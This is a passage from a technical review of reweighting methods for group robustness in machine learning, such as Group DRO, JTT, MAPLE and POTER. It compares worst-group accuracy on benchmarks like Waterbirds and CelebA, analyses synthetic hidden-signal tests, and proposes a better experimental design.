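| Method | Setting 3: average | Worst, predicted from chance | Worst, measured | Setting 4: average | Worst, predicted from chance | Worst, measured |
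|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 68.9 | 52.7 | 50.7 | 66.9 | 50.4 | 50.7 |
| Group DRO | 75.7 | 60.6 | 60.0 | 75.3 | 60.2 | 60.0 |
| JTT | 76.3 | 61.4 | 61.3 | 75.2 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| gDRU+G | 76.8 | 62.0 | 60.0 | 77.3 | 62.6 | 60.0 |
| gDRU+M | 76.4 | 61.5 | 62.7 | 76.9 | 62.1 | 62.7 |
| qDRU+G | 77.1 | 62.4 | 62.7 | 79.4 | 65.2 | 65.3 |
| qDRU+M | 81.0 | 67.2 | 69.3 | 80.4 | 66.5 | 68.0 |

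For all ten methods in both settings, the measured score is within 2.6 points of the prediction, or about two examples in a group of 75. The lowest score would vary by about that much from one set of 500 groups to another. The predictions use a bell curve as an approximation, and exact binomial probabilities would lower them by up to about a point.

The gain in worst-group accuracy therefore largely follows from the gain in average accuracy. In setting 3, qDRU+M beat ordinary training by 18.6 points on the worst group, compared with the 14.6 points expected from the averages alone. It beat qDRU+G by 6.6 points, compared with about 5 expected. Accuracy on the group at the 10th percentile, a steadier measure, is also close to what we would expect if all groups were equally hard. In setting 3, it was 61.3% for ordinary training and 74.7% for qDRU+M, compared with 62.0% and 75.2% expected.

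The predictions fit less closely in settings 1 and 2, where training includes every signal. In five of those 20 results, the worst group scored 3 to 5 points below the prediction. Some groups may have been harder there, but hidden signals can't be the reason.

The lead in average accuracy is still evidence for the hybrid, because sampling error in an average is only about 0.2 points. However, Liu, Zhang and colleagues report only one score per method and setting, with no measure of how much it varies between training runs.

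Accuracy varies much more across real reviewers than across these synthetic groups. On new Amazon users, ordinary training reaches 12.0% accuracy for the worst user and 53.3% for the user at the 10th percentile. If users differed only by chance, its average accuracy would put those figures at about 55% and 65%. The statistics that Liu, Zhang and colleagues report imply a standard deviation of about 14 points across users. Sampling alone would produce about 5 points, and subtracting the variances leaves a true standard deviation of about 13. The synthetic groups therefore lack most of the variation that makes worst-group accuracy worth measuring. Liu, Zhang and colleagues also caution that real groups are noisier, for example because of fake reviews, and that upweighting whole groups may then be safer.

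### Tests in which a feature misleads

Other synthetic tests produce much larger failures by adding a feature that predicts the label in training but misleads at test time. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) uses colored handwritten digits. Color matches the class in 90% of training images but only 10% of test images. After ordinary training, accuracy on one minority group was 3.74%. Retraining with each example weighted according to the first model's uncertainty raised it to 84.58%, while accuracy on the majority groups stayed about the same. That gain is too large to be due to chance, but the training data included the minority groups, so there were minority examples to weight.

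Tests on colored digits also show how much results depend on what the training set includes. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) starts from three sets of digits in which the link between color and label is +90%, +80% and −90%, where the minus sign means the link is reversed. Several standard methods did well on the first two sets and badly on the reversed one. Adding a set at +70% did not close the gap, but adding one at −80% brought accuracy on the worst set much closer to the median. A researcher could therefore make the same methods look fragile or robust by choosing which set to add.

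The result of a synthetic test also depends on how strong the misleading correlation is. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) added artificial correlations to hospital data and tested methods designed for new kinds of data. These methods clearly beat ordinary training only when the correlation was extreme. In those cases, ordinary training relied on the correlation completely and did worse than chance once it was reversed. Even the better methods did far worse than ordinary training did without the added correlation. A test at a single extreme setting can therefore exaggerate how useful a method would be when the correlation is weaker.

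### Hiding one value of an attribute

Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, built a test much closer to the question of hidden signals. They treated each image as a combination of attributes, such as shape and color, and made one attribute the label. They created three kinds of shift by correlating a second attribute with the label in the training data, making some of its values rare, or leaving some out. They call the last case "unseen data shift", which is the same idea as Yang and colleagues' attribute generalization.

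For example, a network might be trained to recognize shapes with no red examples, then tested on all colors in equal proportion. Training must include at least two colors so that the network can learn that color is irrelevant.

Wiles and colleagues compared 19 methods on four synthetic image datasets and two real ones, training more than 85,000 models with five random starts for each setting. JTT did not consistently beat the baselines. Their standard networks already sampled rare parts of the training data more often, so the study compares error weighting with inverse-frequency weighting more than it compares JTT with ordinary training. They did not test Group DRO or any hybrid.

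When some attribute values were missing, the most consistent methods were pretraining on a large photograph collection and standard image augmentation, which trains on altered copies of the images. Both add variation that the training set lacks, which reweighting its examples can't do. But pretraining was best only on the synthetic datasets. Augmentation and a method that discourages the network from encoding where an image came from did best on tissue images from new hospitals, and two other network designs did best on wildlife photographs from new camera locations. The ranking from the synthetic images would have been a poor guide to either real dataset.

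Wiles and colleagues also swapped the roles of shape and color on one synthetic dataset. All the methods were almost perfect at naming the color of shapes the network had never seen, but not at naming the shape of objects in unseen colors. Hiding a value from the network therefore doesn't guarantee a hard test, since it may have little effect on how the network recognizes the label. The hidden signals in Liu, Zhang and colleagues' experiment seem to have this weakness.

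### Several shifts at once

New users may both write about unfamiliar products and have unusual rating habits. In *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) combined the three shifts from Wiles and colleagues' study. In one combination, each shape almost always has its own color in training, while some background colors are missing. They tested 26 methods on 168 pairs of training and test sets, 165 controlled and three from real applications.

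Combined shifts were harder on average than single ones. A correlation between the label and another attribute lowered accuracy the most, followed by missing values and then rare values. Adding missing or rare values to such a correlation barely lowered accuracy further. Tests that hide signals without any misleading correlation, like Liu, Zhang and colleagues' settings 3 and 4, therefore leave out the largest source of difficulty found here.

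The table gives average accuracy in percent for four methods with the same network design. Group DRO and BPA change the weights to balance groups, while RandAugment trains on randomly altered images.

| Method | Controlled data, no pretraining | Controlled data, pretrained | Real data, no pretraining | Real data, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 62.4 | 81.5 | 53.9 | 61.6 |
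| Group DRO | 63.3 | 81.2 | 48.2 | 64.4 |
| BPA | 60.0 | 75.7 | 40.4 | 62.2 |
| RandAugment | 71.5 | 85.3 | 51.9 | 68.3 |

On the controlled data, Group DRO and ordinary training scored within a point of each other. On the real data, Group DRO scored 5.7 points lower than ordinary training without pretraining and 2.8 points higher with pretraining. Each of these real-data scores has a reported margin of error of about 1 to 2 points, so the 2.8-point gain could easily be chance. The near tie on controlled data did not predict the possible loss on real data. The figures are averages over whole test sets, so they may hide gains on the worst groups. Jeon and colleagues did not include JTT, so error weighting remains untested under combined shifts.

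### Dogs on the wrong backgrounds

Generated photographs let researchers control what a test contains while using more realistic images. For *Spawrious*, Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) used a text-to-image model to make 152,064 pictures of four dog breeds against six backgrounds. A captioning model filtered out pictures without a recognizable dog. All the breeds are equally common, so balancing the classes has no effect.

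Half of the tests link each breed to one background. In the easy version, one training set has 97% of bulldogs in the desert and 3% on a beach, and in another the split is 87% to 13%. The other breeds have their own main backgrounds and share the beach. At test time, all the bulldogs stand on dirt, which was the labradors' main background. In the other tests, two breeds share two backgrounds, the other two breeds share two different ones, and the pairs swap backgrounds at test time.

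No combination of breed and background in the test set occurs in training, but in nearly every case the breed and the background each appear there separately. Going by the published proportions, the only exception is corgis on snow in the medium version of the one-to-one test, where no training image has snow.

The table shows average accuracy over all six versions. CORAL, included for comparison, pushes the network to use features that look alike in the two training sets.

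| Network | Ordinary training | Group DRO | CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 63.1% | 63.5% | 70.8% |
| ResNet50, larger | 70.2% | 72.6% | 77.5% |

All the methods were 98% to 99% accurate on new images with the training backgrounds. Group DRO did better than ordinary training in eight of the twelve comparisons, but its average lead was small.

The way this test defines groups helps to explain why. Group DRO treated each of the two training sets as a group. In the one-to-one tests, any weighting of the two sets leaves between 87% and 97% of each breed on its usual background. In the tests with pairs, every training image in both sets fits the misleading pattern, so no weighting can weaken it. Group DRO still led by 8.0 points in one of those tests, with the larger network, but that lead must have another cause, possibly luck in training.

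Error weighting might do better in the one-to-one tests, because it could upweight the dogs on the shared background if the first network misclassified them. In the tests with pairs, it would have no suitable examples to upweight. Lynch and colleagues did not test JTT, so this is a prediction. A comparison of the two rules on these images would also have to define groups by breed and background, since group weighting can't single out the dogs on the shared background with the current groups.

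### When benchmarks disagree

So far, the best method has depended on the benchmark. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) reports that, in published results, the best method on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++, a collection of photographs of objects in different surroundings. Across all the methods, worst-group accuracies on the two benchmarks were negatively correlated. The spread between methods was similar on both, so the disagreement was not due to one benchmark being too easy to separate them.

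Bell and colleagues propose three criteria for a valid benchmark:

- **ERM failure:** ordinary training must do clearly worse on some groups than on others.
- **Discriminative power:** different methods must get different worst-group accuracies.
- **Convergent validity:** the benchmark must agree most closely with benchmarks that are difficult for the same reason.

For the last criterion, they need to measure how much of a task's difficulty comes from the spurious correlation. They train one network with ordinary training and another with inverse-frequency weights, and compare the probabilities that the two give to the correct labels in the worst test group:

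$$K=\log\frac{P(\text{correct labels}\mid\text{weighted network})}{P(\text{correct labels}\mid\text{ordinary network})}$$

$K$ is positive when weighting improves predictions on a group. Bell and colleagues checked $K$ on altered versions of Waterbirds. It rose when they strengthened the link between bird and background, and fell when they used noise to blur the signal from the background.

| Benchmark | $K$ | Spread between groups, ordinary training | Spread between methods, worst group | Convergent validity |
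|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 |
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 |
| Colored digits | 0.80 | 35.68 | 22.45 | 0.24 |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.81 | 10.89 | −0.04 |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 |

The spreads are standard deviations in percentage points. ImageNetBG, which tests whether networks rely on photo backgrounds, failed all three criteria, and MultiNLI failed only the convergent validity criterion.

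The hidden-signal experiment does poorly on the first criterion. Under ordinary training, chance alone produces a spread of about 5.3 points between its groups, and there is little evidence of a true spread beyond that. Bell and colleagues' measure does not subtract sampling noise, so it would overrate the experiment on groups this small. The experiment does separate the methods, whose worst-group accuracies in setting 3 have a standard deviation of 4.9 points, close to the figure for Waterbirds, but it seems to rank them by something other than how they treat groups.

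$K$ is limited as a way to compare weighting rules because it depends on how much one form of group weighting helps. If only error weighting helped on a benchmark, $K$ would be near zero and the benchmark would seem to have little difficulty from spurious correlation. In Liu, Zhang and colleagues' synthetic data, all groups are the same size, so inverse-frequency weighting is identical to ordinary training and $K$ is zero by construction. Bell and colleagues found almost the same results with Group DRO in place of inverse-frequency weights, but Group DRO is also a form of group weighting.

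They advise practitioners to calculate $K$ for their own data and pick the method that does best on the valid benchmark with the closest $K$. In a check on eight datasets, this gave the best result or tied for it on five, but the gains over using the method with the best average were 2.2 points or less. Researchers still mostly test new methods on the same few benchmarks. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, from October 2026, reports better worst-group accuracy than comparable methods on colored digits, Waterbirds and CelebA, which all have a clearly positive $K$. Success on these is weak evidence that a method will work on a task like NICO++, where $K$ was −0.47 and inverse-frequency weights lowered worst-group accuracy.

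### A design that could settle the question

A decisive test would need hidden signals that can lower accuracy on new groups. For example, every group could have a core feature that predicts the label correctly 80% of the time, and each training group could also have one of several style features, which matches the label in 95% of that group's examples. A network could then do well in training by relying on styles, but only what it learned from the core feature would carry over to new groups. Some test groups would have a style that never occurs in training, and others would have a familiar style with its link to the label reversed. The two kinds of test group need separate scores, because training gives a network no information about how an entirely new style relates to the label.

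Each dataset also needs a twin in which some training groups do carry the hidden style. The twins should match in everything else, including the number of groups and examples. If $M$ is the worst-group accuracy of the hybrid and $G$ that of whole-group weighting, the quantity of interest is

$$\left(M_{\text{hidden}}-G_{\text{hidden}}\right)-\left(M_{\text{shown}}-G_{\text{shown}}\right)$$

A positive value would mean that hiding the signal increases the hybrid's advantage. The nearest equivalent in Liu, Zhang and colleagues' data, averaged over their three pairs of methods, is −0.9 points. But their settings with and without hidden signals differ in other ways, such as how many training groups carry any signal.

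The comparison should include JTT and the two controls missing from Liu, Zhang and colleagues' study. One control weights whole groups, with the same total extra weight as the hybrid. The other gives the hybrid's extra weight to randomly chosen examples from the same groups. The experimenter should also vary the share of wrong labels separately, since error weighting is likely to pick out mislabeled examples.

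Larger test groups would remove most of the noise. With 500 groups and a true accuracy of 70% on each, chance lowers the worst score by 16 points with 75 examples per group, 4.4 points with 1,000 and 1.4 points with 10,000. An experimenter can remove the remaining bias by using one sample to find the worst group and a fresh sample from that group to measure its accuracy.

Repeated runs would show how much of the difference between two methods is due to chance. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026), which compares ways of learning from the preferences of different groups, is a good example to follow. It uses 50 random seeds on each of 100 splits of the data, and averages the difference between two methods' scores on the same split and seed. Its margins of error need a special correction because the splits overlap. A synthetic generator avoids this problem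 by producing a new dataset for each repetition. If the difference between two methods had a standard deviation of 3 points across datasets, 50 datasets would give a 95% margin of error of about 0.9 points for the average difference.

Even then, the answer would hold only for the kind of data the generator produces. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) notes that methods that excel on synthetic tasks still left large gaps on the real shifts in WILDS. Matching the generator to real data would make the results more relevant. For product reviews, the generator should be tuned so that ordinary training produces a true spread of about 13 points between synthetic users, as it does between Amazon reviewers.

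## Benchmarks with a known misleading feature

Most published comparisons of group weighting and error weighting use some or all of four datasets: Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments. Researchers know in advance which feature is misleading in each one, and every test group also occurs in training. The results therefore provide little evidence about new groups, but they help explain how error weighting works.

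### The four datasets

| Dataset | Training examples | Label and misleading feature | Link in the training data | Worst group after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 4,795 | Type of bird; background | 85% of birds on water are waterbirds, 2% of those on land | Waterbirds on land (1.2% of the data) |
| CelebA | 162,770 | Blond hair; gender | 24% of women are blond, 2% of men | Blond men (0.9%) |
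| MultiNLI | 206,175 | Relation between two sentences; negation words | 76% of pairs with negation are contradictions, 30% of those without | Neutral pairs with negation (1.0%) |
| CivilComments | 269,038 | Toxicity; mention of a demographic identity | 16% of comments with a mention are toxic, 8% of those without | Toxic comments that mention Christians (0.9%) |

Each MultiNLI example is a pair of sentences, and the classifier decides whether the second contradicts the first, follows from it or does neither (neutral). The misleading feature is the presence of "no", "never", "nobody" or "nothing" in the second sentence. Only 7% of the pairs contain one of these words, so a classifier has to learn other features as well.

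CivilComments has 16 groups, which pair each toxicity label (toxic or not) with each of eight identities. The groups overlap because a comment can mention several identities. Group DRO can't handle overlapping groups, so Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues trained it on four broader groups, defined by whether a comment is toxic and whether it mentions any identity.

Three of the datasets also have a rare class. Only 23% of the birds are waterbirds, 15% of the faces are blond and 11% of the comments are toxic. A method can raise worst-group accuracy on these datasets by correcting for the rare class, even if it does nothing about the misleading feature.

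### JTT and Group DRO in 2021

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues compared five methods when they introduced JTT. They used pretrained networks that were standard at the time, ResNet-50 for images and BERT for text. The table shows worst-group test accuracy.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 57.4% |
| CVaR | 75.9% | 64.4% | 68.0% | 60.5% |
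| Learning from Failure | 78.0% | 77.2% | 70.2% | 58.8% |
| JTT | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |
| *Share of the gap that JTT closed* | *75%* | *81%* | *48%* | *95%* |

The last row shows JTT's gain over ordinary training as a share of Group DRO's gain. The average is 75%, the figure in the final version of Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues' paper. An earlier abstract, still on the proceedings page, gives 85%.

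JTT came this close to Group DRO without group labels in the training data, although it needed them in the validation set. Its average accuracy was 4.2 points lower than with ordinary training. The drop was largest on CelebA, from 95.6% to 88.0%.

### What the error sets contained

JTT might work because its error set contains many examples from the groups with low accuracy, or because the individual examples in it are especially useful. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues investigated this by using the true group labels to examine the error sets after training. The Waterbirds error set contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, but these made up only 19.1% of the set.

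They also reported each group's enrichment, which is how many times more common the group is in the error set than in the training data. We can use these figures to estimate how many images of each group the error set contained. They tuned the upweight factor for Waterbirds and chose 100, so we can also estimate each group's share of the total weight in the second stage.

| Group | Training images | Images in error set | Share of error set | Share of weight before | Share of weight after |
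|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 4 | 1% | 73% | 13% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 139 | 53% | 22% | 48% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 70 | 27% | 4% | 23% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 49 | 19% | 1% | 16% |

More than half of the misclassified examples are waterbirds on water, which fit the misleading correlation. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues suggest that the first model got them wrong because waterbirds are rare. Removing them from this set lowered worst-group accuracy by 6 points.

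The weights may explain this. With the full error set, waterbirds hold 68% of the weight on water backgrounds and 56% on land, so the background is only a weak predictor of the bird. If the waterbirds on water lose their extra weight and the factor stays at 100, their share of the weight on water backgrounds drops to 13%. Water would then predict a landbird, and the network could learn this new misleading correlation.

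An odds ratio summarizes how strongly the feature predicts the label under a given set of weights. If $W$ is the total weight of a group, the ratio for Waterbirds is

$$\text{odds ratio}=\frac{W_{\text{waterbird, water}}\times W_{\text{landbird, land}}}{W_{\text{waterbird, land}}\times W_{\text{landbird, water}}}$$

A ratio of 1 means the background carries no information about the bird. The ratio is 359 in the unweighted training data and about 1.7 with JTT's weights.

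The same calculation gives a very different result for CelebA, where about three quarters of the error set were blond women, who fit the correlation. The chosen factor of 50 raises blond faces from 24% to 88% of the weight among women and from 2% to 29% among men. The odds ratio between hair color and gender rises from 15 in the original data to about 19 after weighting. JTT therefore seems to have raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA by making blond faces count for more, without weakening their link to gender.

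On CivilComments, JTT came even closer to weighting by class. Its error set contained about 97% of the toxic comments and at most about 1% of the non-toxic ones. Upweighting this set by a factor of 6 raised the toxic comments' share of the total weight from 11% to about 43%, nearly balancing the classes. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues mention that label balancing did about as well as Group DRO on this dataset.

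MultiNLI has classes of equal size, and JTT helped least there. The error set contained about 30% of the training data, and neutral pairs with negation were only 2.2 times as common in it as in the data overall. Upweighting the error set by a factor of 6 would raise this group's share of the total training weight only from 1.0% to 1.7%.

### Swapping the examples

Replacing every image in JTT's Waterbirds error set with a random one from the same group lowered worst-group accuracy by only 0.7 points. This suggests that JTT works by changing the groups' weights rather than by selecting particular examples.

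The test is less conclusive for the worst group, waterbirds on land. The error set already contained 49 of the 56 images in that group, so a random draw of 49 from the group would include about 43 of the same images. The swap changed far more of the other two large parts of the set, the 70 landbirds on water and the 139 waterbirds on water.

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues also tried a coarser swap, which did lower worst-group accuracy considerably. They replaced the images whose background matched the bird with random images from both matching groups. Waterbirds made up most of the matching images in the original set but only 23% of those in the training data, so most of the replacements were landbirds on land. The drop in accuracy may come from this change in group proportions. Replacing the mismatched images with other mismatched images lowered worst-group accuracy only slightly.

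Using the true group labels to upweight all the examples that contradict the correlation gave a worst-group accuracy of 75.9% on Waterbirds and 57.2% on CelebA, well below JTT. One problem is that this rule upweights two groups together, whatever their sizes. On CelebA, these are the 1,387 blond men and the 71,629 women who aren't blond, the largest group in the data.

### Keeping the error set fixed

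JTT did worse on Waterbirds when Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues updated the error set every 10 epochs than when they updated it every 50. Updating every 20 epochs gave the lowest worst-group accuracy, 72.1%, while updating every 30 gave 86.8%. They retuned the other settings for each interval. Updating every 50 epochs gave a slightly better result than standard JTT, which keeps the error set fixed and reached 86.7%. The error set can therefore change during training, but it apparently has to stay the same for long enough between updates.

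CVaR may have done worse than JTT partly because it changes its selection at every step. On Waterbirds, the selection sometimes included as few as 20% of the waterbirds on land. The problem on CelebA was instead the small fraction chosen, $\alpha=0.00852$, which led CVaR to upweight only 13% of the blond men, compared with nearly 95% under JTT.

One experiment suggests that a fully trained network can also be used to find which examples to upweight. In *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, Kumar (2026) blurred each Waterbirds training image and checked whether the network's prediction changed. The idea is that a network classifies most images by a shared rule that still works after blurring, but memorizes the exceptions through fine details that blurring removes.

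The test flagged about 70% of the images in each mismatched group, but only 7.3% of the landbirds on land and 3.5% of the waterbirds on water. Kumar then divided each class into flagged and unflagged images and gave the four resulting sets equal weight. Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, while balancing the true groups gave 85.8%. The method needs no group labels and no carefully timed first stage, but Kumar tested it on only one dataset, with one training run per method.

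### Simple balancing as a competitor

If JTT works mainly by shifting weight between groups or classes, simpler ways of doing that should work about as well. Idrissi and colleagues tested this on the same four datasets. They tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method and dataset, and ran each combination five times. The table shows mean worst-group accuracy for the best combination.

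| Method | Group labels in training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 85.5% | 79.7% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% |
| JTT | No | 85.6% | 75.6% | 67.5% | 67.8% | 74.1% |
| Class balancing by sampling | No | 86.1% | 82.9% | 68.0% | 67.5% | 76.2% |
| Class balancing by discarding | No | 82.4% | 79.9% | 64.9% | 51.2% | 69.6% |
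| Group balancing by sampling | Yes | 87.6% | 84.3% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% |
| Group balancing by discarding | Yes | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 87.1% | 86.9% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% |

JTT's mean was only 0.6 points above that of ordinary training, compared with 16.2 points in Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues' study. The gap was smaller mostly because ordinary training did better, reaching 79.7% on CelebA instead of 47.2%. The wider search over settings probably explains that improvement.

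Balancing the classes by sampling matched or beat JTT on three datasets and trailed it by 0.3 points on CivilComments. We would expect this if JTT's error sets on CelebA and CivilComments mainly serve to upweight the rare class. JTT's deficit on CelebA is uncertain because its results there had a standard deviation of 7.7 points between runs.

Group labels still helped. Both forms of group balancing had a higher mean than any method without training group labels, but they trailed Group DRO by about 2 points. That gap comes entirely from MultiNLI, where Group DRO led by more than 8 points. On the other three datasets, balancing by sampling matched Group DRO's mean, and balancing by discarding was slightly higher.

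Idrissi and colleagues suspect that full balancing is too crude for MultiNLI, where few of the pairs contain the misleading words. Discarding pairs until all six groups are equal leaves only 9,126 of the 206,175 pairs. Stopping training early enough to preserve the effect of weighting also limits what the network can learn. Group DRO can adjust the weights more gently. Idrissi and colleagues conclude that simple balancing may be enough only when the misleading correlation affects most of the data. They also question whether the benchmarks represent a real problem, since training on small balanced subsets is enough to do well on most of them.

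### Why equal group weights may not be best

Inverse-frequency weighting gives every group the same total weight. If a group is small, the classifier then depends heavily on a few examples, which may not represent the group well. *Optimizing Importance Weighting in the Presence of Sub-population Shifts* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2024) works out the best compromise between weighting groups equally and limiting this dependence, for a simple linear model with two groups.

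The groups share the same slopes, but their average outcomes differ by $\Delta$. The model has $k$ parameters, the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, and there are $n$ training examples. If the small group makes up $p_{\text{train}}$ of the training data and $p_{\text{test}}$ of the test data, its best share of the total weight is approximately

$$p^*=\frac{p_{\text{test}}+\eta\,p_{\text{train}}}{1+\eta},\qquad \eta=\frac{\sigma^2\,k}{n\,\Delta^2\,p_{\text{train}}(1-p_{\text{train}})}$$

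The group's best share of the weight lies between its share of the training data and its share of the test data. Suppose the group makes up 5% of the training data and 50% of the test data, with 50 parameters and $\sigma^2=\Delta^2=1$. It should then get 46% of the weight with 10,000 training examples, which is close to an equal split, but only 27% with 1,000.

No such formula exists for a neural network, so Holstege and colleagues learned the group weights from data. They repeatedly retrained the last layer with the current weights, measured the loss on held-out examples and adjusted the weights to lower it. They applied this to five methods, including inverse-frequency weighting, Group DRO and JTT, on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI.

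Learned weights improved the target measure in 12 of the 15 cases, at the 10% significance level. This measure was worst-group accuracy for Group DRO and JTT, and accuracy averaged equally over the groups for the other methods. Only five gains exceeded 1 point, and the largest was 5.6 points. Learned weights did worse than the standard ones only for JTT on CelebA.

### Weights that vary within groups

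Some methods learn a separate weight for every example. *Model Agnostic Sample Reweighting for Out-of-Distribution Learning* (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2022) introduced one called MAPLE. It trains a network on weighted examples, measures the network's CVaR on held-out data, and adjusts the weights to lower it. Without group labels in training, MAPLE reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.7% on Waterbirds and 88.0% on CelebA, which were 5.0 and 6.9 points higher than JTT's published results.

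On CelebA, MAPLE's learned weights differed within groups, and the group totals were also unequal. Blond men and dark-haired men each received about 20% of the total weight, and blond women and dark-haired women about 30% each. Hair color was therefore evenly split within each gender, which removes the misleading correlation between hair color and gender. MAPLE's gain over JTT could come from these group totals alone.

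MAPLE did less well on text. When Qiao and colleagues reimplemented it, its worst-group accuracy was 72.7% on MultiNLI, about the same as JTT's published result, and 64.1% on CivilComments, 5 points below JTT's.

Qiao and colleagues' own method, GSR, uses the influence estimates described earlier. Its weights also varied within groups, and their totals differed between groups. The five Waterbirds images with the highest weights all came from the mismatched groups, and one showed a waterbird against a background that blended land and water. A single weight for each group can't reflect differences between images in the same group.

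Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) retrains the last layer on data with equal numbers from each group, and it uses as many group labels as GSR. GSR leads DFR by 1.0 point on average, but the difference varies widely by dataset. The two tied on Waterbirds at 92.9%, and GSR was 1.3 points worse on CelebA, 3.8 points better on MultiNLI and 1.6 points better on CivilComments. Varied weights may therefore help more on text, but the methods also retrain on different data. GSR uses held-out training examples, while DFR uses the validation set.

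Removing the curvature term from GSR's influence estimates lowered mean worst-group accuracy over the four datasets from 82.5% to 79.4%. Poorly estimated weights can therefore lower accuracy by more than varying the weights raises it.

POTER, the method in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, doesn't use errors or losses at all. It builds a reference set from validation images, mainly of the small groups that contradict the correlation. It then looks for the cheapest way to turn the training set into the reference set by matching images of the same class, where a match costs more if the images look less alike to a pretrained network. The calculation gives each training example a score $f_i$, which measures how much extra weight on that example would raise the total cost. The weights are

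$$w_i=\frac{e^{-f_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-f_j/\tau}}$$

where a smaller $\tau$ makes the weights more uneven. On a scale where uniform weighting is 1, the middle half of the weights ran from 0.91 to 16.07 for waterbirds on land and from 0.34 to 7.79 for landbirds on water. A waterbird on a mixed background of land and water also got a larger weight than one on open water, although both images belong to the same group.

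The next table compares the odds ratios that follow from several sets of weights with the worst-group accuracies reported for them.

| Dataset | Weights | Odds ratio | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Equal for all examples | 359 | 72.6% |
| | Kumar's blur test | 13 | 80.8% |
| | POTER | 3.2 | 90.9% |
| | JTT | 1.7 | 86.7% |
| | Inverse frequency | 1 | 87.6% |
| CelebA | JTT | 19 | 81.1% |
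| | Equal for all examples | 15 | 47.2% |
| | POTER | 1.1 | 90.4% |
| | MAPLE | 1.0 | 88.0% |
| | Inverse frequency | 1 | 84.3% |

The accuracies come from different studies with different tuning, so only large differences mean much. Worst-group accuracy is generally high when the weights nearly remove the misleading correlation. But POTER did better than inverse-frequency weighting on both datasets, even though its weights leave a slightly stronger correlation, so the odds ratio can't fully explain worst-group accuracy.

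Varying the weights within groups may account for the rest. A direct test would be to replace each learned weight with its group's average and retrain, much as Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues swapped the images in JTT's error set. The main experiments on MAPLE, GSR and POTER don't include this test, so they show that methods with varied weights work well, but not that the variation within groups is the reason.

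### Results from 2025 and 2026

The worst-group accuracies below come from comparisons published in 2025 and 2026 in *Optimal Transport Reweighting*, *SAGE* and work by Qiao and colleagues. JTT's 2021 results are included for reference.

| Method | Group labels used | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTT (2021) | Validation | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
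| Group DRO | Training and validation | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 70.0% |
| DFR | Validation | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |
| GSR (2025) | Validation | 92.9% | 87.0% | 78.5% | 71.7% |
| POTER (2026) | Validation | 90.9% | 90.4% | – | 71.0% |
| LEIA (2026) | Validation | 90.7% | 85.0% | – | 72.9% |
| SELF | None | 93.0% | 83.9% | 70.7% | – |
| SAGE (2026) | None | 89.5% | 85.7% | – | – |

Methods without group labels in the training data now perform about as well as Group DRO. The best results in the table are only 0.8 to 2.9 points above Group DRO's, and no method is best on all four datasets. Some of these differences could be due to chance. The Waterbirds test set has 642 waterbirds on land, so an accuracy of 91% on that group has a standard error of about 1.1 points.

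SELF and SAGE did well without group labels. SELF uses disagreements between two models to choose a roughly balanced set of examples and then retrains the last layer. SAGE generates new images instead of giving extra weight to existing ones, which avoids a weakness of JTT, where the network sees the same few misclassified examples repeatedly. SAGE clusters similar training images, fine-tunes an image generator on them and produces more images for the rare clusters. It also generates a balanced set for retraining the last layer.

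Better pretraining can reduce the need for weighting. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) starts from models pretrained on images and text and trains them further to ignore backgrounds. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds stayed above 90% even when every waterbird in the training set was on water and every landbird on land, which left no mismatched birds to upweight.

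## Experiments with wrong labels and wrong group records

If an example's label is wrong, a classifier that has learned the right pattern will predict a different label. Error weighting counts this as a mistake and gives the example extra weight. It does the same with a correct label that nobody could have predicted, such as the five stars for the shoes with fading color. Group weighting raises the weight of such an example only along with the rest of its group, so its share of the group's total weight stays the same. However, wrong group records cause group weighting to give examples the wrong weights. Error weighting avoids this problem because it doesn't use group records in training.

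### A worked example with 1,000 examples

Suppose a training set has 1,000 examples and two possible labels, and 20 of the examples belong to a rare group. The groups don't depend on the label. A first model predicts the true label for the other 980 examples and the wrong label for all 20 rare ones.

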